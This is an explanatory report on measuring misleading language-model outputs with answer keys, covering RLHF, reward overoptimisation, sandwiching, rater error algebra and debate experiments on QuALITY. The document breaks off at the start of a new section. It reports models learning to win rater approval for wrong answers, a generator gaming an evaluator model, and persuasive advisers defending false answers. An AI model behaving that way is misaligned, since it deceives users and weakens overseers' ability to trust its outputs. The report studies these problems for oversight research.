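# Tasks with checkable answers in the study of misleading model outputs

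## Why raters' approval alone cannot show that they were misled

Companies that build language models use people's ratings both to train the models and to judge how good they are. A rating records what a person thought of an output, not whether the output was right, and people do approve wrong answers, particularly when the task is hard or time is short. A misleading output is one that is wrong but that raters approve anyway. To count misleading outputs, a researcher has to know which outputs were wrong without asking the raters. Studies of the problem therefore rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers: reading comprehension questions with an answer key, programming problems with automatic tests, and mathematics with verified answers or proofs.

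An answer key here is any record of which outputs are correct that does not depend on the judgement of the raters under study. Papers also call it ground truth or gold labels. Researchers need one because of how developers use ratings in training.

### Training a model on ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was developed around goals that nobody can write down as a rule. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish with the question of who is president of the United States. Only the question has a right answer, but a person can usually say which poem she prefers, and RLHF turns such preferences into a training signal.

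Developers start with a model that already answers questions conversationally. They sample several outputs for the same prompt, and raters mark which of two outputs they prefer. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, on these comparisons. It is usually a copy of the first, altered to return a single number, or score, for any piece of text. Training adjusts it until the outputs that raters preferred tend to score higher. The standard formula, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, converts the gap between two scores into a probability. If outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, raters prefer A with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of 2 means about 88%.

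In the last step, the first model generates new outputs, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgements, and optimising hard against it produces outputs that score well because of its errors.

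The reward model reflects what raters habitually overrate as well as what they rightly value. Lambert lists some known habits, such as favouring longer answers, certain kinds of formatting, completions that open well, and answers that agree with the user's stated beliefs.

When a task has checkable answers, developers can reward the model directly for being right instead of relying on ratings. Lambert treats this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as a newer companion to RLHF. Researchers studying misleading outputs deliberately train on ratings, or on something that imitates ratings, and use the answer key only to score the result. The checkable task thus stands in for the many tasks where only ratings are available.

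### Correctness, approval and the proxy reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities that are loosely called "reward". Correctness ($R^*$) is whether an output is right according to the answer key. Human approval ($R^{\text{human}}$) is whether a rater, typically one person with limited time, judges it right. The proxy reward ($R^{\text{train}}$) is the signal that training optimises, usually the reward model's score.

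The proxy reward can diverge from raters' approval without anyone being misled. Wen and colleagues cite a summarisation model whose developers rewarded it for a high ROUGE score, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary. Its summaries were barely readable, and anyone who read them would have rejected them.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this gap opens up as training goes on. Human comparisons were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the raters' part. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The proxy reward kept climbing. The large model's score, which they call the gold reward, climbed at first and then fell. For best-of-$n$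 sampling, in which the language model produces $n$ outputs and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, the gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the outputs have moved from those of the starting model. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and optimisation beyond that point lowers the gold reward.

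Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but did not find a clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their law, the gain over the starting model grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developers allow. It fitted their experiments well, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and up to 300,000 comparisons. When data is the limiting factor, doubling the gain means raising $M$ to the fourth power, ignoring constants, for instance from a hundred comparisons to a hundred million.

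The gold model in these two papers stands in for the raters, and Aouad and colleagues define the gold reward as an encoding of human preferences, so "gold" does not mean correct. If raters like confident wrong answers, the gold reward includes that preference, and a larger set of comparisons only makes the proxy copy it more faithfully. These scaling laws therefore describe how far the proxy reward is from raters' approval, but not how far that approval is from correctness.

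Wen and colleagues argue that this second gap is more harmful because people can't throw away a bad output they don't recognise as bad. They also consider it harder to produce in an experiment. The model is trained on feedback from the proxy, not from the raters who will later judge it, so a trick that raises the proxy reward must also work on people. There is some reason to expect this, because the reward model was fitted to human judgements and shares some of their weaknesses.

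### What a rise in approval can mean

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported that labellers found the outputs of InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 after RLHF, more appropriate than GPT-3's. Some of that is presumably real improvement, but the labellers' judgments measure their approval, which could have risen because the outputs got better, because they became more misleading, or both.

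Suppose raters approve 60 of a model's 100 answers before training and 70 of 100 afterwards. The model may now get ten more questions right. It may instead get the same number right but have become more convincing, so that raters accept ten wrong answers they would earlier have rejected. It could also explain its correct answers more clearly, so that raters no longer reject ten of them by mistake. Any mixture of these changes could produce the same 70 approvals. With an answer key, a researcher can distinguish these cases by separating the correct answers from the incorrect ones, then comparing the size of each group and its approval rate before and after training.

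Raters cannot tell which of their own approvals are mistaken. A rater who notices a mistake withdraws her approval, so the mistaken approvals that remain are those where she noticed nothing. Extra raters help to the extent that their mistakes differ. When one approves and another objects, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. If the argument for a wrong answer convinces all of them, they approve it unanimously, just as they would a right answer. The reward model cannot resolve this either, because it is trained on the same kind of ratings.

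*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows how badly an approval signal can fail on its own, though with a language model in place of human raters. The researchers trained one model, the generator, on the verdicts of an evaluator model that answered questions about each solution. Accuracy on reasoning problems rose early in training. When training continued long after accuracy had levelled off, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the generator had come to produce wrong solutions to which the evaluator answered "Yes". Someone watching only the reward would have seen steady progress. The researchers saw the collapse because they had the true answers, and giving the evaluator those answers for as few as 1% of prompts prevented it. People may be harder to mislead than that evaluator was.

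Researchers can also examine the language of the outputs. In the experiments of *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating above 80%. On one benchmark, Marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. These increases are what one would expect if approval had come partly from persuasion. But an answer can be vague or plain whether or not it is correct, so a count of slippery phrases is a poor substitute for a record of which answers were wrong. Wen and colleagues had such a record, and found that approval rose after RLHF while correctness barely changed.

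### Where answer keys come from

Some keys rest on human judgement, some on running a program, and some on derivation or formal proof.

Some answer keys consist of human judgements, made by people who had more time than the raters or fuller access to the material. QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, is the usual example. Three to five people with no time limit decided each answer, while the raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment had three minutes. It is reasonable to trust the slower readers more. But the key is still a vote among people, and if a wrong option remains attractive after a full reading, the key may contain the same error as the ratings.

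Researchers check answers to programming problems by running the code. Each problem in the APPS collection comes with 34 tests on average, and Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed all of them. The result does not depend on who runs the tests, but people designed them, and a program can pass them all and still have a fault that none of them checks for.

In mathematics, the answer key may be a final answer that others can rederive or a formal proof that a program can check step by step. With a formal proof, nobody has to judge the reasoning, but someone still has to decide whether the formal statement expresses the question as a person would ask it.

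People are therefore involved in every kind of key. Lambert similarly observes that, in evaluation generally, models now do much of the scoring but people still have to create the benchmarks and the ground-truth labels. When a researcher describes a key as independent of the raters, it is independent only of these raters, under the time limits and access they had. If the QuALITY raters had unlimited time, they would be doing the same job under the same conditions as the people behind the key, and there would be no particular reason to call a disagreement between them the rater's error.

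### Sandwiching

Researchers also create such a difference in knowledge deliberately, in a design called sandwiching. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) described it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, building on a 2021 proposal by Cotra. They were studying scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that outperform their supervisors at most of what a task requires. No such system existed to practise on, so they proposed choosing a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts.

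The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model using whatever technique the researchers want to test. They may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. They stop when they are convinced they have succeeded, and the experts then score the results. In Bowman and colleagues' illustration, people with no clinical training, who may not consult clinicians or the medical literature, try to make a language model give only sound medical advice.

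The non-experts work without expert help so that the result shows how well they do alone. If experts answered questions along the way, a good outcome might be due to their help. People who supervise a system that knows more than any of them will have no expert to turn to, and the experiment is meant to show in advance how often they would be wrong while feeling sure.

In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design by using existing answer keys in place of live experts. They created the gap in knowledge either by asking exam questions on specialist subjects that most people have never studied or by allowing five minutes for questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. They acknowledge that without experts, they cannot easily measure the best performance an expert could have drawn from the model.

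Experiments on misleading outputs use the sandwiching setup to ask a different question. Sandwiching tests whether people with a good technique can oversee a model that knows more than they do, while Wen and colleagues asked whether a common training method makes the overseers' job harder. Both need a more reliable source of answers than the overseers. Once a model surpasses every expert on a task, only a program or a proof checker can still supply an answer key, and many tasks allow neither. Bowman and colleagues hope that by then people will trust the techniques enough to use them without experts.

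### Misleading as an effect

"Misleading" here means that raters approved a wrong output. The term therefore includes innocent mistakes that raters overlook and excludes deliberate falsehoods that they catch. None of these measurements involves examining what goes on inside the model.

Optimisation can produce the effect without anything resembling a motive. If raters tend to accept wrong answers that come with a confident argument, the reward model will score such answers highly, and training will make them more frequent, whether or not anything in the model represents a rater or a belief. Wen and colleagues call the phenomenon "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended", meaning unintended by the developers. They contrast it with experiments in which researchers deliberately produced the behaviour by instructing a model to deceive, training it on malicious examples, or designing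 rewards that invite exploitation. They measured approval and correctness before and after training, and the results would be the same whether the model somehow represented its raters' weaknesses or had habits that happened to exploit them. The measurements therefore don't establish a motive, although the title's description of models that learn to mislead may sound like a claim about one.

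## How an answer key turns approvals into error rates

Crossing the key's record of right and wrong outputs with the raters' approvals and rejections gives four counts:

| | Right by the key | Wrong by the key |
|---|---|---|
| Raters approve | $a$ | $b$ |
| Raters reject | $c$ | $d$ |

The misleading outputs are in cell $b$. The usual measures are all ratios of these four counts. The next table gives their formulas, with $N = a+b+c+d$, and their values for an invented model that answers 200 questions before training and again afterwards. Cases A and B are two possible results of the training.

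| Measure | Formula | Before | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | $a+c$ | 100 | 100 | 130 |
| Right outputs that raters approve | $a$ | 80 | 80 | 104 |
| Wrong outputs | $b+d$ | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Wrong outputs that raters approve | $b$ | 40 | 60 | 28 |
| Approval rate | $(a+b)/N$ | 60% | 70% | 66% |
| Correctness rate | $(a+c)/N$ | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| Rater error rate | $(b+c)/N$ | 30% | 40% | 27% |
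| False positive rate | $b/(b+d)$ | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| False negative rate | $c/(a+c)$ | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Approval rises in both cases, but the model answers more questions correctly only in case B. In case A, all 20 extra approvals go to wrong outputs. In case B, the model answers 30 more questions correctly and the raters are as good at judging as before, so they approve 24 more right outputs and 12 fewer wrong ones. Someone who saw only the ratings would prefer case A, because approvals rise by 20 there and by only 12 in case B.

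The rater error rate measures misleading less directly than the false positive rate does, because it also depends on how many outputs are wrong. Suppose training had made the model worse, so that it gave 50 right outputs and 150 wrong ones, and raters still approved 80% of the right outputs and 40% of the wrong ones. Their error rate would rise from 30% to 35%, although no wrong output had become more convincing. The error rate would also rise if raters grew suspicious and rejected more of the right outputs.

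Papers differ in the terms they use and in what they count as positive. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) lists five names for the share of positive cases that a test correctly identifies, including recall, sensitivity and hit rate. In this report, a false positive is a wrong output that raters approve. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that judge other models' outputs, and it counts an output as positive when the judge flags it as incorrect. Its false positive rate is therefore the share of good outputs that the judge rejects, which this report calls the false negative rate.

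### Approval as an estimate of correctness

Write $\theta$ for the correctness rate, $t$ for the share of right outputs that raters approve and $f$ for the false positive rate. The approval rate is then

$$p = \theta t + (1-\theta) f.$$

With primes for the values after training, the change in approval splits exactly into three parts:

$$p' - p = (\theta'-\theta)(t-f) + \theta'(t'-t) + (1-\theta')(f'-f).$$

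The three parts are, in order, the changes due to correctness, to approval of right answers and to approval of wrong answers. In case B, only the correctness part is non-zero, at $0.15 \times 0.4$, or 6 percentage points. In case A, only the part for wrong answers is non-zero, at $0.5 \times 0.2$, or 10 percentage points.

The same identity shows how far approval can be from correctness at a single moment. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that approves 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its mistaken approvals and mistaken rejections balance when 75% of answers are right. When fewer are right, mistaken approvals outnumber mistaken rejections and approval overstates correctness. When more are right, approval understates it. For the invented raters, the errors balance when two thirds of answers are right,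 which is why approval in case B, at 66%, comes so close to the true 65% even though the raters misjudge 27% of the outputs.

If $t$ and $f$ are known, a researcher can run the identity backwards. Lee and colleagues use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{t-f}.$$

For the invented model before training, this gives $(0.6-0.4)/(0.8-0.4)$, or 50%, which is correct. If someone measures $t$ and $f$ only once, before training, and keeps using them afterwards, the correction still works in case B. In case A, it gives $(0.7-0.4)/0.4$, or 75%, for a model that is still right half the time. The correction assumes that the raters' error rates have not changed, but an experiment on misleading outputs is meant to find out whether they have.

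*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this going wrong with real data. Fiedler had two larger models judge the answers of two small ones, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. By the judges' raw approvals, it scored 12.7 and 11.5 points lower, because both judges were much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased the error, leaving Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model separately. His judges were language models, but the same algebra applies to any judge.

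### Comparing questions that both models got wrong

Wen and colleagues compute the false positive rate only on questions that the model answered wrongly both before and after RLHF. They do this because training changes which outputs are wrong, and some errors are easier to spot than others.

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong outputs before training: 50 on easy questions, where raters approve 20%, and 50 on hard questions, where they approve 60%. The false positive rate is 40%. Training then fixes 40 of the easy ones and changes nothing else. Raters approve 2 of the 10 remaining easy outputs and 30 of the 50 hard ones, so the false positive rate is now 53%. It rose only because the model improved. A comparison restricted to the 60 questions the model got wrong both times correctly shows no change, because the rate on those questions was also 53% before training.

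Comparing only the questions that both models got wrong leaves less data. If each of two models is right half the time, independently of the other, only about 62 of 250 questions remain. If raters approved 40% of the wrong outputs on them before training and 60% afterwards, the 95% interval for the 20-point rise would run from about 3 to 37 points, treating the ratings as independent. Precision depends on the number of wrong outputs that people judged, not on the total number of outputs. Feng and colleagues account for this when they estimate a judge's error rates from a small set of outputs that people have labelled. The uncertainty in each rate shrinks only with the number of labelled outputs of the relevant kind.

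Two models' errors are unlikely to be independent, especially when one model was trained from the other. If questions differ in difficulty, both models will tend to fail on the same ones, so more than 62 questions will remain, but hard questions will be overrepresented among them. The rate then describes how raters perform on hard questions, not on the model's average mistake. It also leaves out every question that the model got right before training and wrong afterwards, even though any of those wrong answers that raters approve are misleading outputs produced by training.

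Wen and colleagues avoided most of the loss through sampling. Of their 250 questions, about 100 were ones both models got wrong and about 100 were ones both got right. With 100 questions, the interval in the example above narrows to about 6 to 34 points. They drew the other 50 from questions only one model got right, and reweighted the results to estimate approval, correctness and rater error on an ordinary mix of questions. Because those 50 questions represent every case in which training fixed or broke an answer, that part of the overall estimates is rather noisy.

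How much a comparison limited to wrong answers holds fixed depends on the task. If a question has only two options, any two wrong answers to it are the same, and only the arguments for them can differ. In programming tasks, one wrong program may fail on a single unusual input and another on nearly every input. If raters approve the first more often, that may be because it is closer to being right.

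Questions that both the starting model and the trained model get wrong are not necessarily hard. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), a critique that re-ran part of the experiment, reports that the starting model answered "B" 88.5% of the time and that the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time. Models like these may both get a question wrong simply because the right answer was the other letter.

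### When the key is wrong

So far the key has been perfect. Suppose instead that a share $q$ of the outputs marked wrong are really right, as can happen when a test suite or a mathematics set contains a mistake. If raters approve these outputs as often as other right ones, the measured false positive rate is

$$\hat f = (1-q)f + qt.$$

Suppose raters approve 30% of wrong outputs (the true false positive rate) and 80% of right ones, and $q$, the share of outputs marked wrong that are actually right, is 20%. Out of 100 outputs marked wrong, 80 are wrong and raters approve 24 of them. The other 20 are right and raters approve 16. The measured false positive rate is therefore 40%, and 16 of the 40 approvals counted as rater errors come from errors in the key.

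An answer key can also mark wrong outputs as right, which lowers the measured approval rate for right outputs. Suppose a share $r$ of the outputs marked right are really wrong, and a share $q$ of those marked wrong are really right. If raters approve right outputs at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$, the measured gap between the two approval rates is $(1-q-r)(t-f)$, so the raters look less able to tell right from wrong than they are.

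This holds only if the raters' mistakes are unrelated to the key's. Foody, writing about classification in medicine and remote sensing, explains that an imperfect reference usually makes a classifier look worse than it is when the classifier's errors are independent of the reference's, but can make it look better when both tend to err on the same cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the same warning about medical tests. Shared errors are the main worry with misleading outputs, because a wrong answer that fooled both the key's makers and the raters is recorded as a right answer that raters correctly approved.

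One might hope that a faulty key would affect the measurements before and after training equally, and so cancel. Subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

$$\hat f' - \hat f = (1-q')(f'-f) + q'(t'-t) + (q'-q)(t-f).$$

If $q$ and $t$ both stay the same, the constant error cancels and the measured change is the true change multiplied by $1-q$. With $q$ at 20%, a true rise from 30% to 50% appears as a rise from 40% to 56%. In this case, the key's errors hide part of the effect but can't create one.

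Training that makes right answers more persuasive can raise the measured false positive rate even if raters approve truly wrong answers no more often than before. This happens when the answer key marks some right answers as wrong. If these make up 20% of the answers marked wrong ($q$), and raters' approval rate for right answers ($t$) goes from 80% to 95%, the measured false positive rate rises by 3 points.

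A change in $q$ does more damage, and it can happen simply because the model improves. Suppose a key wrongly rejects 5% of right outputs and has no other faults, and raters always approve 30% of wrong outputs and 80% of right ones. If the model gets 100 of 200 questions right, the key marks 105 outputs wrong, 5 of them by mistake, and the measured false positive rate is 32%. If the model gets 180 right, the key marks only 29 wrong, 9 of them by mistake, and the measured rate is 46%. The rate rises even though the raters and the key are the same, because when the model makes fewer real errors, the key's mistakes make up a larger share of the outputs marked wrong.

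The both-wrong restriction helps with mistakes in the answer key in some tasks. If the key marks both of the model's answers to a two-option question wrong, the model gave the same answer twice. Any mistake in the key therefore applies to both outputs, and $q$ is the same. This does not hold for programs, because a faulty test can reject one correct program while the other is rejected correctly.

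Anyone who knows how often the key is wrong can correct for its errors. Rearranging the formula for $\hat f$ gives $f = (\hat f - qt)/(1-q)$. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives more general formulas for medical tests, which recover the true numbers of ill and healthy patients from the apparent numbers and the reference's error rates. Estimating the key's error rates requires checking at least part of it against a more reliable source.

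People often start by reviewing the cases where the judge and the key disagree. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) did so for a language model that judged answers based on source passages. The researchers had planted false claims, and their label recorded whether an answer had adopted the planted claim, but the judge was asked to flag any factual error. Human reviewers looked at 25 answers that had avoided the planted claim but that the judge had flagged anyway. They found no genuine false alarms. Of the 25 answers, 22 contained some other error, 2 had the wrong label and 1 was unclear. Most of the apparent mistakes arose because the label covered fewer errors than the judge was asked to find. Reviewing disagreements is a good way to find such mismatches, but it will miss errors that the raters share with the key.

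### What the rates leave out

A false positive rate does not distinguish raters who believed a wrong answer from raters who guessed. If raters notice the error in 20% of wrong outputs and toss a coin over the rest, they approve 40% of the wrong outputs. The rate is also 40% if they notice the error in 60% and sincerely believe the other 40%. Coin tossing alone cannot take the rate above 50%, so the 60% rate in case A means that some raters were either convinced or inclined to approve when in doubt.

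The approval rate for right outputs can help explain a rise in false positives. Raters who guess more often should approve fewer right outputs, as long as they had been approving more than half of them. If false positives rise while approval of right outputs holds steady, persuasion is the more likely explanation, though not the only one, since the right outputs may have become clearer at the same time. If both rates rise, the raters may have become more lenient, perhaps because everything the model writes now reads better.

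Confidence ratings might separate these cases, and Wen and colleagues collected them. Raters chose 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% confidence that an output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. A rater who was unsure, at 50%, therefore counted as not approving. If training moves her from 50% to 75% on a wrong answer, that adds a false positive, even though she hadn't spotted the error before. If it moves her from 75% to 100%, the false positive rate doesn't change, even though she is more badly misled.

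The confidence figures are also hard to interpret, because the payment scheme rewarded raters for overstating their confidence. For programs, raters earned \$9 for a correct verdict and \$1 for an incorrect one at full confidence, \$4 and \$2 at 75% confidence, and \$2 for "unsure". A rater who thought a verdict was equally likely to be right or wrong would expect \$5 from claiming certainty, \$3 from claiming 75% and \$2 from answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues designed the scheme to discourage "unsure", and they caution against treating the answers as true probabilities.

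An answer key can be used to check a model's answer but not its reasoning. In the reading comprehension task, an output counts as right if the model picked the right option, whatever its argument. If a model guesses between two options and invents a quotation to support its guess, it will be right half the time, and a rater who believes the quotation will then be recorded as having judged correctly. If a rater instead rejects a right answer because the quotation is invented, that counts as a false negative.

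## Reading comprehension questions with an answer key

Most experiments on reading comprehension take their questions from *QuALITY*, a dataset introduced by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). It has 6,737 questions about 381 English texts, mostly old science fiction stories. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and each question has four options. Pang and colleagues built the dataset to test language models on long documents. It also suits research on misleading answers, because a person who hasn't read the story must take on trust things that someone who has read it knows.

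### How readers fixed the answers

Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most of them with a degree or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers read each text, and each wrote ten questions about it. Every question then went to two groups of readers.

In one group, five people saw each question and its options, had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and then had five more seconds to choose an answer. If most of them chose wrongly, the question counted as hard, as about half of the final questions did. The purpose was to find questions that nobody could answer by searching for a phrase. These readers' accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they became better at searching. A question from the last round therefore had to be more difficult to count as hard, which makes the boundary between hard and easy a little arbitrary.

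The other group had no time limit. Three readers, or five for the questions reserved for testing models, read the whole text and answered. They also noted whether each question had a single best answer and which wrong option was most tempting. The option with more than half the votes, counting the question writer's vote, became the correct answer in the key. Pang and colleagues dropped any question that had no such majority or that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable.

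They then checked the key by giving 367 questions to new readers, three for each. The majority choice matched the key on 93.5% of all the questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. So on about one hard question in nine, three careful readers with no time limit disagreed with the key or had no majority answer. Agreement among the original readers was fairly high, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some of this agreement comes from the procedure, because the researchers replaced a reader's answers with someone else's when that reader disagreed with the writers on at least 40% of the questions about a text. This removed careless readers, but also anyone who understood the story differently.

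*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) estimates the key's errors more directly. The study used only hard questions on which all the unhurried readers had agreed, and people who had read the stories rated the official answers. They rated 10% of the answers arguable and 3% wrong. If half of the arguable answers count as errors, the key is wrong on about 8% of these questions.

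Errors in the answer key matter more for a better model, because a larger share of its answers marked wrong are actually right. Consider questions with two options, where raters approve 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If 7.5% of the key is wrong, the measured false positive rate rises by about 3 points for a model that is right half the time, and by about 10 points for one that is right 80% of the time. A comparison of the two models could therefore show a 7-point difference caused entirely by errors in the key.

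### Limiting time and withholding the story

Experimenters keep raters less well informed than the people who made the key in one of two ways.

Some studies give the rater the story but too little time to read it. This imitates a rater who could check an answer properly but won't, because checking takes longer than the job allows. The rater can still look up any particular claim, so they may catch a false statement about the text.

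Other experiments withhold the story, so the rater sees only the arguments and the quotations that the arguing side chooses to show. This setup imitates a supervisor who lacks the model's knowledge and cannot acquire it. Experimenters usually have software mark which quotations appear word for word in the story, so the rater has some firm evidence.

In both cases the rater depends on what the model says about the story. Fiction helps because raters don't know the events beforehand. In 91% of debates in Michael and colleagues' study, judges gave each of the two options a probability between 45% and 55% before hearing any argument.

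Limiting readers' time handicaps them less reliably than hiding the story, because people differ so much in how they use the time. In a study by Bowman and colleagues, one participant answered 89% of questions correctly within five minutes and without help, while the others averaged 49%. Neither handicap puts readers in the position of a supervisor who has all the facts but cannot follow the reasoning, because any competent reader could answer these questions given the story and enough time.

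### Asking an unreliable model for help

Bowman and colleagues used the five-minute limit in their trial of sandwiching. Five people worked on 100 QuALITY questions with a chat assistant that had the whole story in its context, and then on another 100 without the assistant. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model trained with RLHF. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that it would get less than three quarters of the questions right if they simply asked it for the answers. They left out the participant who scored 89% unaided, better than the model's best result.

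| Who answered | Accuracy on QuALITY |
|---|---|
| People alone | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 86.0% |
| Unhurried readers, from Pang and colleagues | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone. The trial's other task, exam questions from specialist subjects, had a similar pattern but smaller gains. People alone scored 57.2%, the best version of the model scored 65.6%, and the two together scored 75.4%.

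These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible if the model really knew more than everyone else. Participants who answered together were also sometimes confidently wrong. Their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 89 questions, but was right on only 88% of those, leaving about 11 wrong answers. Confident errors like these matter most in a study of misleading outputs, and they occurred with a model that nobody had trained to persuade these people.

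The participants' notes partly explain their success. The most reliable strategy was to ask the assistant for a quotation containing the answer and then search the story for it. When the assistant paraphrased, they searched for a distinctive term it had mentioned, such as "radium gun". They trusted it less on questions of interpretation, where it tended to invent things or make too much of weak hints.

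### One adviser or two opponents

Bowman and colleagues' assistant was trained to help, but other researchers have studied what happens when someone argues for an answer whether or not it is true.

In the earliest of these studies, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired human writers to argue for the right option and for one tempting wrong option, with up to three snippets of the story as support. Crowd workers then had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two options. With the story alone, they were right 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. Adding the snippets raised this to between 72% and 74%, and adding the arguments as well lowered it to between 68% and 72%.

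In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added counter-arguments and gave judges five minutes. Judges who saw no arguments were correct 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.2% for those who saw both rounds, a difference well within the noise. Judges in both studies could look at the story and saw arguments for both sides whenever they saw any, so these results give little idea of what one persuasive adviser could do.

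Michael and colleagues had judges answer questions about a story they could not read. In debate, two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers, while the judge asked questions and decided when to stop. In consultancy, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time by design. They describe consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which raters cannot tell true from false and the model learns only to sound truthful. They ran both arrangements with people arguing, many of them from a university debating team, and with GPT-4 in the same roles.

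In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with stronger models. The table gives the share of questions on which the judge chose the correct answer from two options.

| Study | Who argued | Who judged | No help | One adviser | Two opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | not measured | 74% | 84% |
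| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Judges did better with two opponents in three of the four rows. The exception is GPT-4 in 2023, which argued poorly. It quoted less than half as much of the story as people did and often repeated itself.

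The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge approves, is the most direct measure of how often judges are misled, but an average over right and wrong advisers hides it. When the adviser is wrong exactly half the time, the judge's accuracy is $(t + 1 - f)/2$, where $t$ is the share of right answers that the judge approves and $f$ is the false positive rate. Human advisers who argued for a wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time. Since overall accuracy was 74%, judges must have approved about 88% of right answers. GPT-4 convinced the judge only 13% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can recognize a clumsy lie, but still have reason to doubt an adviser when they catch no lie. They add that GPT-4 may lie poorly partly because it was trained to be helpful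 and honest.

To make the advisers more persuasive, Khan and colleagues then sampled up to 16 versions of each argument and had another model, which had not seen the story either, pick the one most likely to convince a judge. This is best-of-$n$ sampling with a model standing in for the rater, so it resembles optimising for approval. With a single adviser, the judge became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive, because the selection helped advisers arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. In debates, accuracy rose with persuasiveness. The judge in these runs was GPT-4-Turbo, so the size of the effect with human judges is still unknown.

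The result may not generalise far beyond tasks where the story is hidden from the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran the comparison on nine tasks with answer keys, including QuALITY, mathematics and logic, using language models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on all nine. But judges that could read the text did at least as well without debate, and on tasks where nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Kenton and colleagues concede that a single adviser is a weak baseline when it has to defend wrong answers half the time.

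Kenton and colleagues also tested advisers that choose which answer to argue for, as real assistants do. The judge was about equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen rightly or wrongly, so $t$ and $f$ were about equal and an approval carried no information about correctness. Debate reduced this problem, though judges did slightly worse when the adviser was right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens the single adviser to ordinary use, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. The main difference is that judges in these experiments have been told to expect lies. Someone who uses an assistant that is usually right has less reason for suspicion, so the 40% rate may be too low an estimate for ordinary use of an adviser as skilled as those students.

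### Weak judges and people with opinions

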